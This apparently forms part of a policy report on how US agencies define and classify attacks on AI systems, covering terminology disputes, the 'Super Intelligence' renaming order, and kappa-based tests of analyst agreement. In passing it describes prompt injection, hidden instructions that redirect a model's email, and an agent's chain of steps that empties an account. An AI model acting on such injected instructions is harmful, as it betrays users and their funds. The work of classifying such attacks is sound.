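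"Evasion" is similarly hard to define because it depends on what counts as a "wrong output". A wrong output is easy to recognise when a classifier labels a bus as a truck. But a language model that follows hidden instructions may write a good email to the wrong person, and an AI agent may take ten steps that each look reasonable but together empty an account. To cover all three cases, "wrong output" has to include false labels, unwanted messages and series of actions. NIST has added new headings in successive editions rather than broadening the old ones that far.

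Musser and colleagues point out that a model's vulnerabilities may be short-lived when developers keep retraining it on new data. Vulnerabilities can also differ between copies of a model adapted to different devices. Two agencies that test nominally the same system a week apart may therefore get different results and think they disagree about what a vulnerability is.

Official revision schedules can be slow. Under the process the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe, revision of a doctrine publication begins three and a half years after it is issued and must finish by the five-year mark. On that schedule, the next edition of the cyberspace doctrine is due by December 2027. NIST updated its taxonomy to cover AI agents in much less time.

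Definitions based on effects seem to last longer than those based on techniques. Congress adopted the federal agencies' definition of "incident" in 2014, and NIST, NSA and CISA could still use it in October 2026 for guidance on training AI. It refers to harm to information and systems, without naming a technology. But definitions based on effects are also vaguer, as the case of the painted containers showed. The agencies could keep a stable definition and attach a dated list of examples, including disputed ones, which would be easier to revise.

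### Whether the differences are worth keeping

Some disagreement is useful because agencies with different jobs need different limits. A federal office may want to know whenever an employee breaks its chatbot rules, since it can retrain that employee. If CIRCIA's reporting rule used the same definition with no other threshold, a power company might have to tell the government within 72 hours each time someone opened a banned chatbot. CISA would then have to find the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones.

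The military's narrow meaning of "attack" may also be a safeguard. The Joint Chiefs note that some defensive actions outside the military's own networks can amount to a use of force, depending partly on the damage the threat has caused. Calling every case of model copying an attack would blur the difference between theft and damage when a commander has to decide how to respond.

Spring and colleagues make a more general argument based on the idea of a "trading zone", where groups with different cultures exchange things of value. The groups need some shared language, but they can keep their own ways of working. "Boundary objects", which people on both sides recognise and can use, help with this. Spring and colleagues give the example of the CVE-ID, the number assigned to a known software vulnerability. A software maker can use it to track a repair, and a network defender can use it to find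 affected machines.

The rules for assigning CVE-IDs allow for disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. If a product's owner considers something a vulnerability, the organisation assigning the number must accept that. If the organisation decides that the flaw violates the product's security policy, it should treat the flaw as a vulnerability. If a newly reported flaw only has a negative impact, the organisation may treat it as a vulnerability. Agencies could assign shared numbers to AI incidents under similar rules, so that one agency's decision to log an event would not commit the others to its definition.

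This is still a loose analogy from cybersecurity, and the looseness causes problems. People can agree that a problem exists while nobody has a clear duty to fix it, as happened with the classifier flaw that had no CVE-ID. Differences in definition also do more harm when they are hidden, because nobody can allow for them.

A crosswalk answers much of the objection because it leaves each agency's limits in place and shows where they differ. For example, an entry for copying a model through queries could note that NIST calls this an attack, that it would probably count as exploitation under military doctrine, and that it may not be a "cybersecurity threat" in law if it breaks only consumer terms of service. A reader can then see that the three descriptions are compatible.

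Some differences aren't worth protecting. An agency that wants to keep its own wording should be able to name the duty, power or payment that would change if it adopted another agency's. The military can do this for "attack", and CISA can for "cyber incident". An office that can point only to habit has a weaker case, because somebody has to maintain every extra row in a crosswalk.

A crosswalk is also not enough when agencies need a single answer, for example when they publish a joint total or decide who will lead the response at the port. One agency then has to accept another's definition for that purpose, or somebody with authority over both has to choose one.

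## Choosing who sets the terms

No official below the president has authority over every agency that deals with adversarial AI. If the agencies can't agree on one definition, they could turn to a voluntary working group, a standards body, Congress or the president. These options differ in how fast they work, whom they cover and whether their decisions are binding.

### Two sets of rules

The choice is harder because the law treats national security systems separately. NIST writes security standards for other government systems, some of them compulsory for civilian agencies, but none binds national security systems. Those have their own rule-making committee, the CNSS, which publishes its own glossary, CNSSI 4009. A NIST definition of "poisoning" is therefore not binding on a classified targeting system.

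At the port, the split could divide the camera tool itself, because the military unit's side might be a national security system while the company's side would not be. Two analysts could then use different glossaries to describe the same painted containers, and both would be following the rules. NSA could face this problem within its own work, because its AI centre serves both national security systems and the private companies that supply the military.

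Presidents can instruct both sides, but they tend to give each separate instructions. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security, on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explains the order, lists separate tasks for national security systems and for the Defense Department's information systems. The CNSS had 30 days to make the cyber defence of national security systems a priority.

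NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems can still use each other's terms. NIST already reprints terms from the committee's glossary, CNSSI 4009, on its website. The committee could likewise adopt NIST's terms for attacks on AI, but someone would have to persuade or order it to do so.

| Who sets the terms | Speed | Reach | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary working group | Months to get started | Whoever chooses to join | None |
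| Standards body (NIST) | Over four years for the first finished taxonomy, 14 months for the next edition | Anyone who finds the terms useful, including companies and other governments | None for the taxonomy |
| Congress | Hard to predict | Whatever the law covers, on both sides of the split | Strong, until Congress changes the law |
| President | One week in the case of "Super Intelligence" | Executive agencies on both sides of the split | Strong within existing law, until a president revokes the order |

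### The Adversarial AI Working Group

Defense and NSA staff formed the A2IWG in 2019 and 2020. Version 1.1 of its charter, from March 2020, covered the Defense Department and made participation voluntary. Organisations could join easily, but the group couldn't require anyone to use its definitions.

The group held a two-day online workshop in July 2020 for government staff and contractors. On its event website, A2IWG (2020) listed the expected outcomes as information sharing, community awareness, networking and the launch of the group, with no mention of a glossary. The organisers described the definitions of their discussion topics as "simply starting points" that could change. One topic was "Model Decay vs. Model Attack", the old problem of telling whether a model has got worse by itself or somebody has tampered with it.

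The workshop's organisers ruled out classified information and anything restricted to the Defense Department or to government staff. They planned to hold classified discussions at later events. Participants could therefore compare definitions in general terms, but not test them on the most sensitive cases.

By September the group had widened its membership. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020) described it as a forum for both Defense and the intelligence community. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Army organisations and the seventh at an NSA laboratory. They wanted members to find partners and avoid duplicating one another's research. Duplication could easily happen, because DARPA's existing programme was about "deception" and its intelligence counterpart's was about "trojans", so someone searching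 for either word could miss the other programme.

The paper did little to settle the vocabulary. The charter treats adversarial AI as broader than adversarial machine learning, but Shipp and colleagues mostly write the two together as "A2I/AML" and never explain the difference. They refer readers to NIST's 2019 draft for a fuller taxonomy.

The charter relied on that draft too. The group planned to revise its own terms once NIST had finished, which was sensible in March 2020, when the comment period had just closed. But NIST never finished the draft and completed its successor in January 2024, so keeping to the plan would have meant waiting almost four years.

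It isn't clear that the group lasted that long. In June 2026 its event website still listed the chair as "TBD" and showed nothing later than the 2020 workshop. The group may have carried on in closed or classified meetings, or its members may have moved to other work. Some of its language did survive. In a May 2022 briefing for CSIAC, Nathaniel Bastian, who co-wrote the paper, defined adversarial AI in words close to the charter's, including "deceive" and "manipulate".

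Officials in a working group wrote the common definitions for recreation fees described earlier, so the A2IWG's history doesn't prove that voluntary groups fail. Those officials needed the definitions to carry out a new law and write a handbook, while the A2IWG had three broad research topics and no product that depended on agreed terms.

A newer voluntary group has more definite plans. In February 2026, ATARC, a non-profit that brings government and industry together, drafted a charter for a working group on AI and cybersecurity, and it had a later version by June. The draft *Cyber-AI Convergence Working Group Charter* (2026) provides for white papers, guidance and a government chair from NIST. The group's terms could enter NIST's work through that chair. But the group's mission includes both securing AI systems and using AI for cyber defence, so it will have to keep those two subjects separate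 in its own documents.

### NIST and its outside authors

NIST's advantage is that people outside the US government help to write its terms. It publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, and then decides what to change. Staff from universities, companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have co-written its taxonomy. An American agency that adopts the taxonomy gets terms that some suppliers and allies already know. This would help at the port, where the company that sold the camera tool might be foreign.

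NIST's lack of an operational role also makes it fairly neutral, and an agency that dislikes a definition can comment on it in public.

Agencies can comment on NIST's taxonomy, but NIST may decline their requests, and an agency that disagrees with the decision may ignore it because the taxonomy is voluntary. The comments are also public, so a military unit can hardly use them to explain that a definition doesn't fit a classified operation. The comments NIST receives may therefore leave out some of the hardest cases.

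NIST's timetable can be another obstacle. The latest draft is open for comment for less than six weeks, so a large department has little time to consult its offices and lawyers before it replies.

### Definitions that Congress writes

The definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code dates from 1 January 2021. According to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, it comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorization act. Congress passes a defence authorization act almost every year to set policy for the armed forces.

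The law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. The port's camera tool, which decides which containers to flag, easily fits this definition, as does an AI agent that makes payments. The wording doesn't require a system to have learned from data, so a program that follows hand-written rules might also qualify. This is close to the A2IWG's view that AI is broader than machine learning.

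The definition describes what a system does rather than how it works, so it covers chatbots even though Congress adopted it almost two years before ChatGPT came out. But its breadth also makes it a poor guide to security. It covers both a simple spam filter and the most powerful language model, without defining what counts as an attack on either.

Congress has also defined at least one security term, "counter-artificial intelligence", but only for the section of law that set up NSA's AI centre. CISA and the FBI can still use "counter-AI" in another sense, or not use it at all.

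A wider definition in law could bind agencies on both sides of the split, which neither NIST nor the CNSS can do alone. The yearly defence act would be a convenient place for it. But a mistake would be hard to correct, because the definition would stay until Congress found time to amend it, whereas NIST can add an attack to the next edition of its taxonomy. Congress could instead leave the details to an agency, as it did with incident reporting, but CISA's long delay over that rule shows that this may only move the argument to the agency.

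Legislation therefore seems best suited to the few terms that create a duty or release money.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

The president can act much faster. Trump announced the new name for AI on 22 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He was speaking at the United Nations General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then ran a poll on social media, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". He signed the order a week after the speech. According to Stanciuc, it cites no consultation other than the poll.

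The White House order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other papers that are not statutes. In *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis of the order, Dickey explains that agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The order applies only as far as the law allows.

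The White House argued that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they first spoke of "artificial intelligence", and that the new name better reflects their promise and growing capabilities. It also objected that the old name implies that AI merely imitates human thinking, whereas the best current systems "amplify human ingenuity". In early December Trump called the new name "a much more accurate term".

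These reasons fit some AI systems better than others. The White House was describing the most advanced models, but the order defines super intelligence (SI) as anything that meets the definition of AI in section 9401(3). That includes the camera at the port gate, which somebody fooled with paint.

The name was also an existing term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* before the order. AI developers generally use "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. A port operator who reads about an "SI-enabled attack" could reasonably wonder whether the attacker used an ordinary chatbot or a system more intelligent than any person.

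The order left the legal question for later, giving Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence for Congress to consider, along with any changes to existing laws that refer to AI. The deadline was 28 November. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, although Kratsios could have sent one to the White House privately. The old statutory definition was still in use on 6 December, when Giella (2026) described the order's results in the Newsweek article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

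Giella reported that officials had mostly complied, but that some departments were mixing the two names. The State Department called an international agreement on AI supply chains its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the same web page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence in science, but six of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Renaming one of them, "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" (AXIS), would also mean changing its acronym.

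These examples come from a few web pages, so they don't show how common mixed terms are across the government. Apart from the risk to database searches mentioned earlier, they look fairly harmless. A reader of the State Department's page can probably tell that both names refer to the same technology.

The order has little force outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom of California has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" despite "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". A port in California could now receive a federal warning about SI and a state warning about AI for the same attack.

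Congress may not follow either. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. Lieu would keep it for advanced language models that are close to super intelligence or have reached it. If Congress used his definition in legislation, "SI" would mean one thing in a statute and another in an agency's report on implementing that statute.

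The order's effect on industry is less certain. According to Stanciuc, Trump posted two pages of the document that also carried the signatures of six technology leaders, including those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But a signature doesn't oblige a company to rename its products or rewrite its incident reports. As Dickey notes, contracts, company policies and state laws may keep using "AI", so organisations will have to manage both sets of terms.

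### A new label with the old meaning

The order changed a label across much of the government within weeks, but it resolved none of the disagreements about adversarial AI. If the three agencies in the earlier example had all obeyed the order, they would have relabelled their totals "adversarial SI", but the totals would still be five, eight and ten.

NIST's work shows that changing the label was much easier than mapping the terms. Its draft with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems" came out 41 days after Trump signed the order. The Software Engineering Institute had responded to the 2019 draft by asking NIST to map its machine-learning terms onto its cybersecurity terms, and the 2025 edition still lacked a full mapping. Replacing "AI" mostly takes a careful search through a document, while a mapping requires people to decide whether "attack" means a method or an event and then explain every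 case in which the answer matters.

Renaming AI also left every agency's duties, budget and cases unchanged, because the order kept the statutory meaning. But if agencies agreed that "adversarial AI" excludes AI-written phishing, the total for an agency that had counted phishing would fall from eight to five. That agency might then have to explain to Congress why the threat it was funded to counter had shrunk.

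The order was not meant to settle security terms, but it attached the new name to a definition that already existed in law, so an official who is unsure what SI covers can look it up. A joint glossary could similarly tie "incident" to a named section of the U.S. Code instead of creating another definition.

A president could also use the same power to settle what a term means. For example, the president could order every agency to leave phishing out of its count of attacks on AI, and the agencies would have to comply as far as their own laws allowed. This would be the quickest way to end a dispute that the agencies cannot end themselves. But NIST took comments on its taxonomy for months and still missed problems that practitioners noticed. A definition that officials wrote in a week would probably contain more mistakes, and the agencies would have to repeat them.

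Orders work less well when they require agencies to build something. In 2025 the White House ordered the creation of a centre for sharing information about AI security. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, could describe only an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A common vocabulary is more like that centre than like a new name, because people have to negotiate it, learn it and keep it up to date.

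Definitions set by a president can also be short-lived. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. An agency that had built its incident forms around the order's definitions would have had to decide whether to keep using them once they had no legal authority. Agencies that want a vocabulary to outlast an administration could use an order to start the work but publish the definitions in a separate document.

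### The White House task force and CISA

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which could take on the job of setting common terms. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) gives the fullest account of its membership.

| Role | People |
|---|---|
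| Head | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence |
| Vice chairs | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer |
| Other members | Vice President JD Vance; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Outside advisers | Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State; David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI |

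The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, so it has the rank to settle a dispute between departments. Defense and the intelligence agencies are well represented. The members named in press reports include no one from Homeland Security, the FBI or NIST, though those lists may be incomplete.

CISA's absence has attracted the most attention. The task force is to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, AI companies and civil society, and CISA was set up to do much of the infrastructure work. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported on 2 November that public discussions of the task force had left CISA out, and that experts feared the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

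CISA had been losing influence for some time. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had taken a secondary role in the response to hacking threats from Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems. An industry source told Axios that cuts and uncertainty at CISA had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

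In June, Executive Order 14409 gave CISA, the Treasury and NSA joint responsibility for setting up a classified process for testing AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, insisted that the agency was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the order, Cybersecurity Dive reported. More than a thousand people had already left the agency, including many of its experts on AI security. Of the three bodies, only CISA seems to have nobody to represent it on the task force. The Treasury has Bessent, and NSA belongs to both Hegseth's department and Clayton's intelligence community.

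A staff shortage may explain some of this. McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and was still waiting for a permanent director in November. Trump had nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of information security at the software company Palantir. A new director might win the agency a seat, but would first need enough staff for it to take part.

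This matters for a common vocabulary because the people who choose the terms tend to favour ones that suit their own work. Under its charter, the task force is to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society". Read literally, this means threats that people create with AI, such as phishing and fake videos. It may or may not include attacks on AI systems, which are the main subject of NIST's taxonomy. A glossary based on this charter could start from the broader meaning of adversarial AI without anyone having decided that it should.

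The task force's first report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. It will cover the risks and opportunities of AI and how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, according to Riley. CISA has spent years on a rule about which breaches companies must report. If the task force defined a reportable AI incident without consulting CISA, a port operator could face one definition in the White House's recommendations and another in the rule it must obey.

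There are reasons not to exaggerate the problem. Nobody has announced that the task force will write a vocabulary, and CISA still takes part in joint work at a lower level. The month Trump announced the group, CISA, NIST and NSA published guidance with a shared definition of a "control incident". CISA also appears to be picking up terms from the other side of the legal split. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that the agency's November guidance to staff uses language familiar from military and intelligence planning. Sharing these terms may help CISA communicate with the Pentagon, though not necessarily with the people who run a port.

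Clayton's leadership could even be an advantage, because Clayton's office, ODNI, produced the Cyber Threat Framework. If the task force wanted a common vocabulary for adversarial AI, it could begin by asking the framework's developers how they got civilian agencies to accept it.

### Dividing the work

The agencies could take their terms from more than one source. NIST could define technical terms such as evasion and poisoning, because it already has a taxonomy and a way to hear objections. The CNSS could adopt those definitions for national security systems, or publish a crosswalk where its own rules require different ones. Congress would need to act only on terms that create legal duties.

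That would leave disputes unresolved, such as whether "adversarial AI" includes hostile use of AI. NIST can't settle them for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and a voluntary group might discuss them for years. The task force could set a deadline for the agencies to agree and name one official to decide if they don't. This would not need new legislation, since Clayton's group is already supposed to recommend ways for agencies to respond better under their existing powers.

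Whether or not CISA joins the task force, it should have a formal say before that official decides. So should NIST, the FBI and the Coast Guard, whose staff would have to use the chosen definitions. Each agency could have two weeks to identify any duty, power or payment that a proposed definition would change.

The A2IWG's wait for NIST also suggests that any group that depends on another body's draft should set a date after which it will go ahead with the best version available. If NIST has not finished its new edition by then, the agencies could use the 2025 edition and revise their list when the new one is published.

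## Testing whether agencies apply the terms alike

Agencies can agree on a definition and still classify the same case differently. Suppose two agencies define an attack on AI as "a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave", and a mail filter then blocks an email containing hidden instructions for an AI system. One agency counts the email as an attack because somebody made the attempt, while the other leaves it out because no system misbehaved. Neither agency will notice the difference until somebody compares their records.

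Agencies can test whether they apply the terms alike by giving analysts from each agency the same case files, having them label every case independently, and comparing the labels. The analysts need the same evidence and the same edition of the definition. Otherwise, the test will measure differences in what they know as well as in how they interpret the terms.

Each agency should supply at least two analysts. If colleagues in the same office disagree as often as analysts from different agencies, the wording is probably unclear. If colleagues agree with each other but not with those from other agencies, each agency has probably developed its own reading, and clearer wording may not be enough to change it.

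### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two analysts label alike, but some of that agreement is luck. Two people who tossed coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the analysts would agree if each kept the same number of yes answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree only as often as chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

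In the invented results below, one analyst from each of two agencies reads 100 reports and decides whether each describes an attack on an AI system.

| Test | Both yes | Both no | Only first yes | Only second yes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 40 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Revised definition | 45 | 45 | 6 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
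| Attacks are rare | 1 | 93 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

In the first test, the first analyst says yes to 55 reports and the second to 50. By chance, both would say yes to 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the reports and both would say no to 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, so they would agree on 0.50 of them. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which means the analysts achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

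After the agencies revise the definition, kappa rises to about 0.80. With 100 reports, the margin of error is roughly ±0.17 before the revision and ±0.12 after it, so the improvement is probably real. The same improvement measured on 20 reports could easily be due to chance.

The last row shows why raw agreement misleads when attacks are rare. The two analysts agreed on 94 per cent of reports, but nearly all of those obviously didn't describe attacks. At least one analyst answered yes for seven reports, and both did for only one of them. If one analyst had answered no every time without reading the files, the two would still have agreed on 96 reports, and kappa would have been zero.

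There is no official pass mark for agreement. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter convention for a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, in which only values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and those from 0.67 to 0.80 support tentative ones. A result of 0.75 could therefore be reported as substantial agreement or as grounds for only tentative conclusions, so agencies should choose their threshold before they see the result.

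### Studies of AI incidents

None of the studies described here tested government agencies on adversarial AI. Most measured agreement within a single research team, whose members had often worked on the categories together, so separate agencies would probably agree less.

The newest, from October 2026, covers 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed children or might have. Two members of Jiao's team labelled the reports independently, and the team measured their agreement on 150 chosen at random. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what had gone wrong. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag that marked a plausible worst case when nobody could confirm the full harm. The boundary between improper and malicious use was one of the hardest to draw. Agencies would face much the same difficulty whenever they had to decide whether an event involved an adversary.

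Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations respond to AI incidents, for example by withdrawing a product or denying responsibility. Two people independently labelled 300 records, choosing up to five labels per record from a list of 32. Kappa across all the labels was 0.76, but they chose exactly the same labels for only 81 records.

Agreement also varied widely between labels, which the average did not show. For "Conflict of Interest Protections", both people chose the label for one record and neither chose it for 290. One person alone chose it for two records, and the other alone chose it for seven. They agreed 97 per cent of the time, yet kappa was 0.17. "Environmental Impact Management" was almost as rare, but both people gave it to the same ten records and kappa was 1.00. So people can apply a rare label consistently if they can recognise it. Agencies should calculate kappa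 for each term, because the average could be high even if analysts agree on "evasion" but not on "poisoning".

The study closest in subject is *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a form for reporting AI security incidents. Three of the researchers labelled five incidents from existing databases. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index (the number of labels they had in common for an incident, divided by the number of different labels they used). The index doesn't correct for agreement by chance, and five incidents is a very small sample. The three disagreed most about harm, a subject on which two of them had much less background than the third.

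Both teams also tried language models. Bieringer and colleagues got an overlap of only about 0.55 between ChatGPT and their human coders. Popchanovska and colleagues had better results with GPT-5-mini. Its labels matched each person's labels more closely (kappa of 0.84 and 0.88) than the two people's labels matched each other. Agencies may therefore want a model to suggest labels in everyday work, but they should keep it out of the test. If analysts at two agencies start from the same model's suggestions, they may agree because they both accepted those suggestions.

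### Studies of attack labels and severity scores

Agreement on attack techniques seems to be similar. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two cybersecurity researchers checked 147 labels from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue against 25 threat reports. They reached a kappa of 0.67 on a version of the measure that gives partial credit for near misses. They were judging existing labels, which may be easier than choosing from the whole catalogue. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), people who labelled sentences with ATT&CK techniques reached a kappa above 0.70.

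These studies didn't use NIST's codes, which may be harder to apply consistently. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, points out that codes 015 (indirect prompt injection) and 027 (misaligned outputs) describe identical attacks in terms of different goals. The guide's own scheme sorts attacks by technique, and six of NIST's codes correspond to its single heading for prompt injection. Agencies could therefore score the test twice, once for the exact code and once for the broad technique, to see whether disagreements come from the analysts or the codes.

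The largest body of evidence concerns ordinary software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines eight judgements about a flaw, such as how hard it is to exploit, into a severity score from 0 to 10. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, July 2026) compared the scores of 44,180 flaws in NIST's National Vulnerability Database with those given by the organisations that assign CVE numbers, including CISA. For 194 of the 266 organisations, the typical (median) flaw differed from NIST's entry on at least one of the eight judgements.

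Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing agencies, but it wasn't a blind test, because NIST's analysts could see the organisations' published scores. Organisations were also inconsistent in their own scoring. Microsoft, for example, gave different scores to flaws it had described in identical words.

Ratings made under different schemes can agree no more often than chance would predict. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with three other systems for ranking the same flaws, and kappa was between −0.01 and 0.01 in every comparison. The systems measure different things, such as severity and the likelihood of an attack. Similarly, if one agency used NIST's codes and another used ATLAS, a low kappa would be little evidence of how well either agency understood its own scheme.

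*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of individual users. In the winter of 2020–21, 196 people who used CVSS at work each scored four problems from a set of eight. They had to judge "scope", meaning whether a flaw in one component can harm others. For all five flaws on which these answers were compared, about 60 per cent of people said no and 40 per cent said yes, and agreement was close to zero on a scale that runs to 1.

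Another flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, where it would run whenever somebody visited. Under the official guidance, this attack requires action by the victim, because the victim has to open the page. Only 58 per cent gave that answer. Many people apparently didn't know the rule, and about 30 per cent had never read the CVSS documents.

People who used the documents during their assessments did better, but those with more years of CVSS experience did not. All the personal factors together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores, so reading the documents is not enough by itself to make scores consistent. Wunder and colleagues attribute the variation more to unclear parts of CVSS.

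Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them changed at least one severity rating. Analysts at different agencies are unlikely to agree with each other more reliably than they agree with their own earlier answers. A test of agencies should therefore repeat a few cases after some months, to show how much of the disagreement comes from individual analysts' inconsistency.

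### Choosing the cases, including secret ones

A random sample of past reports shows how often agencies will disagree in ordinary work. But it may contain so few attacks that a single answer can change the result. In the rare-attack example, kappa would have risen from 0.22 to 0.42 if the second analyst had agreed with the first that one more report described an attack. Popchanovska and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a sample in which most labels appeared at least ten times. Agencies could do the same for poisoning or evasion, but they should report the result separately from that of the random sample, because kappa depends partly on how common a label is.

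The agencies should also include accidents, failed attacks and events of unknown cause, because any definition would look good if tested only on obvious attacks. If each agency contributes the same number of cases, no one agency's usual work will dominate. The agencies should remove existing labels from the files and avoid famous cases, since analysts may remember how others classified those.

Secrecy makes this harder, because some analysts may not be able to see the cases that most need testing. Most of the files could still come from public collections, such as the case studies in ATLAS. For the rest, analysts with clearances could label real cases on a classified network, using the same form and definitions as everyone else. They would need to release only the four counts for each term, or just the kappa if even the number of cases was sensitive.

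Analysts without clearance could label disguised versions of the secret cases. To check the disguises, the organisers could split the secret cases into two similar halves and give cleared analysts one half undisguised and the other disguised. If the analysts agree much more often on the disguised files, the disguises have probably made the cases too easy. Analysts should label only what is in the file. Otherwise, a military analyst who knows who was behind an attack will be working from different information than a CISA analyst who doesn't.

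### Using disagreements to rewrite a definition

The kappa shows how much the analysts disagree, but the organisers have to read the disputed cases to find out why. In the first invented test, there were 25 of them. Suppose that nine of the 15 reports that only the first agency called attacks were about phishing emails written with AI. Suppose also that six of the ten that only the second agency called attacks were prompt injections that a filter had blocked. Two additions to the definition would then deal with 15 of the 25 disputes:

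- An attack counts whether or not it succeeds.
- The attacker must try to manipulate an AI system, so using AI as a tool against people does not count.

The agencies should test the new wording on reports the analysts haven't yet discussed. Analysts who have just argued about a phishing email will remember what they decided, so their agreement on it is little evidence that they would agree on the next one. The agencies should also calculate kappa before anyone discusses the answers, as Jiao's team did, because discussion can produce agreement without making the definition any clearer.

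Labelling studies offer some practical methods. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two people labelled about a fifth of 156 incidents at an AI service, settled their differences and refined the rulebook. Engineers then labelled the incidents, and a second labelling of 31 of them gave a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. With so few incidents, the plausible range was 0.75 to 1.00.

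*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) calculated kappa separately for each attack technique. The team relabelled 981 sentences for techniques with a kappa below 0.7, rechecked a tenth of those sentences and met to settle the remaining disagreements. Agencies could use the same approach to focus on the few terms they apply differently.

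Sometimes a definition needs a rule for what to record when the evidence is incomplete. The *CTI2TTP* annotators often disagreed when a sentence made clear that data had been stolen but not how. Some chose the most likely technique and others left the label blank. The researchers added guidance on such cases and used examples in training. An agency analyst who knows that a model is misbehaving, but not whether somebody poisoned it, needs the same kind of rule. Many CVSS users never read the documentation, so the rule should appear on the form, beside the box the analyst fills in.

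Other disagreements don't require new wording. When Zhang and colleagues asked NIST and other organisations about conflicting scores, they learned that some came from human error and some from a lack of guidance, while in other cases the organisations were right to differ. Correcting the label is enough if an analyst misread a file, but if two agencies differ because their legal duties differ, the form should have a separate field for each answer.

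A higher kappa doesn't always mean a better definition. Agencies could reach almost perfect agreement by counting only attacks that someone has confessed to, but they would miss nearly all attacks. Before adopting a revised definition, they should list the reports it newly excludes and ask the people who handle such cases whether leaving them out is acceptable.

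## Using the terms in incident reports and keeping them current

Most staff will see a joint glossary's definitions in reporting forms, filing deadlines and rules about which agency takes charge, and will never read the glossary itself. The wording therefore has to work in those places too.

### Reporting an incident

CISA revised its online cyber incident form on 9 November 2026. The form now includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and it uses ATT&CK terms for what people observed, Mascellino reported. Consistent terms let CISA compare reports, look for connections and warn other potential targets, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026).

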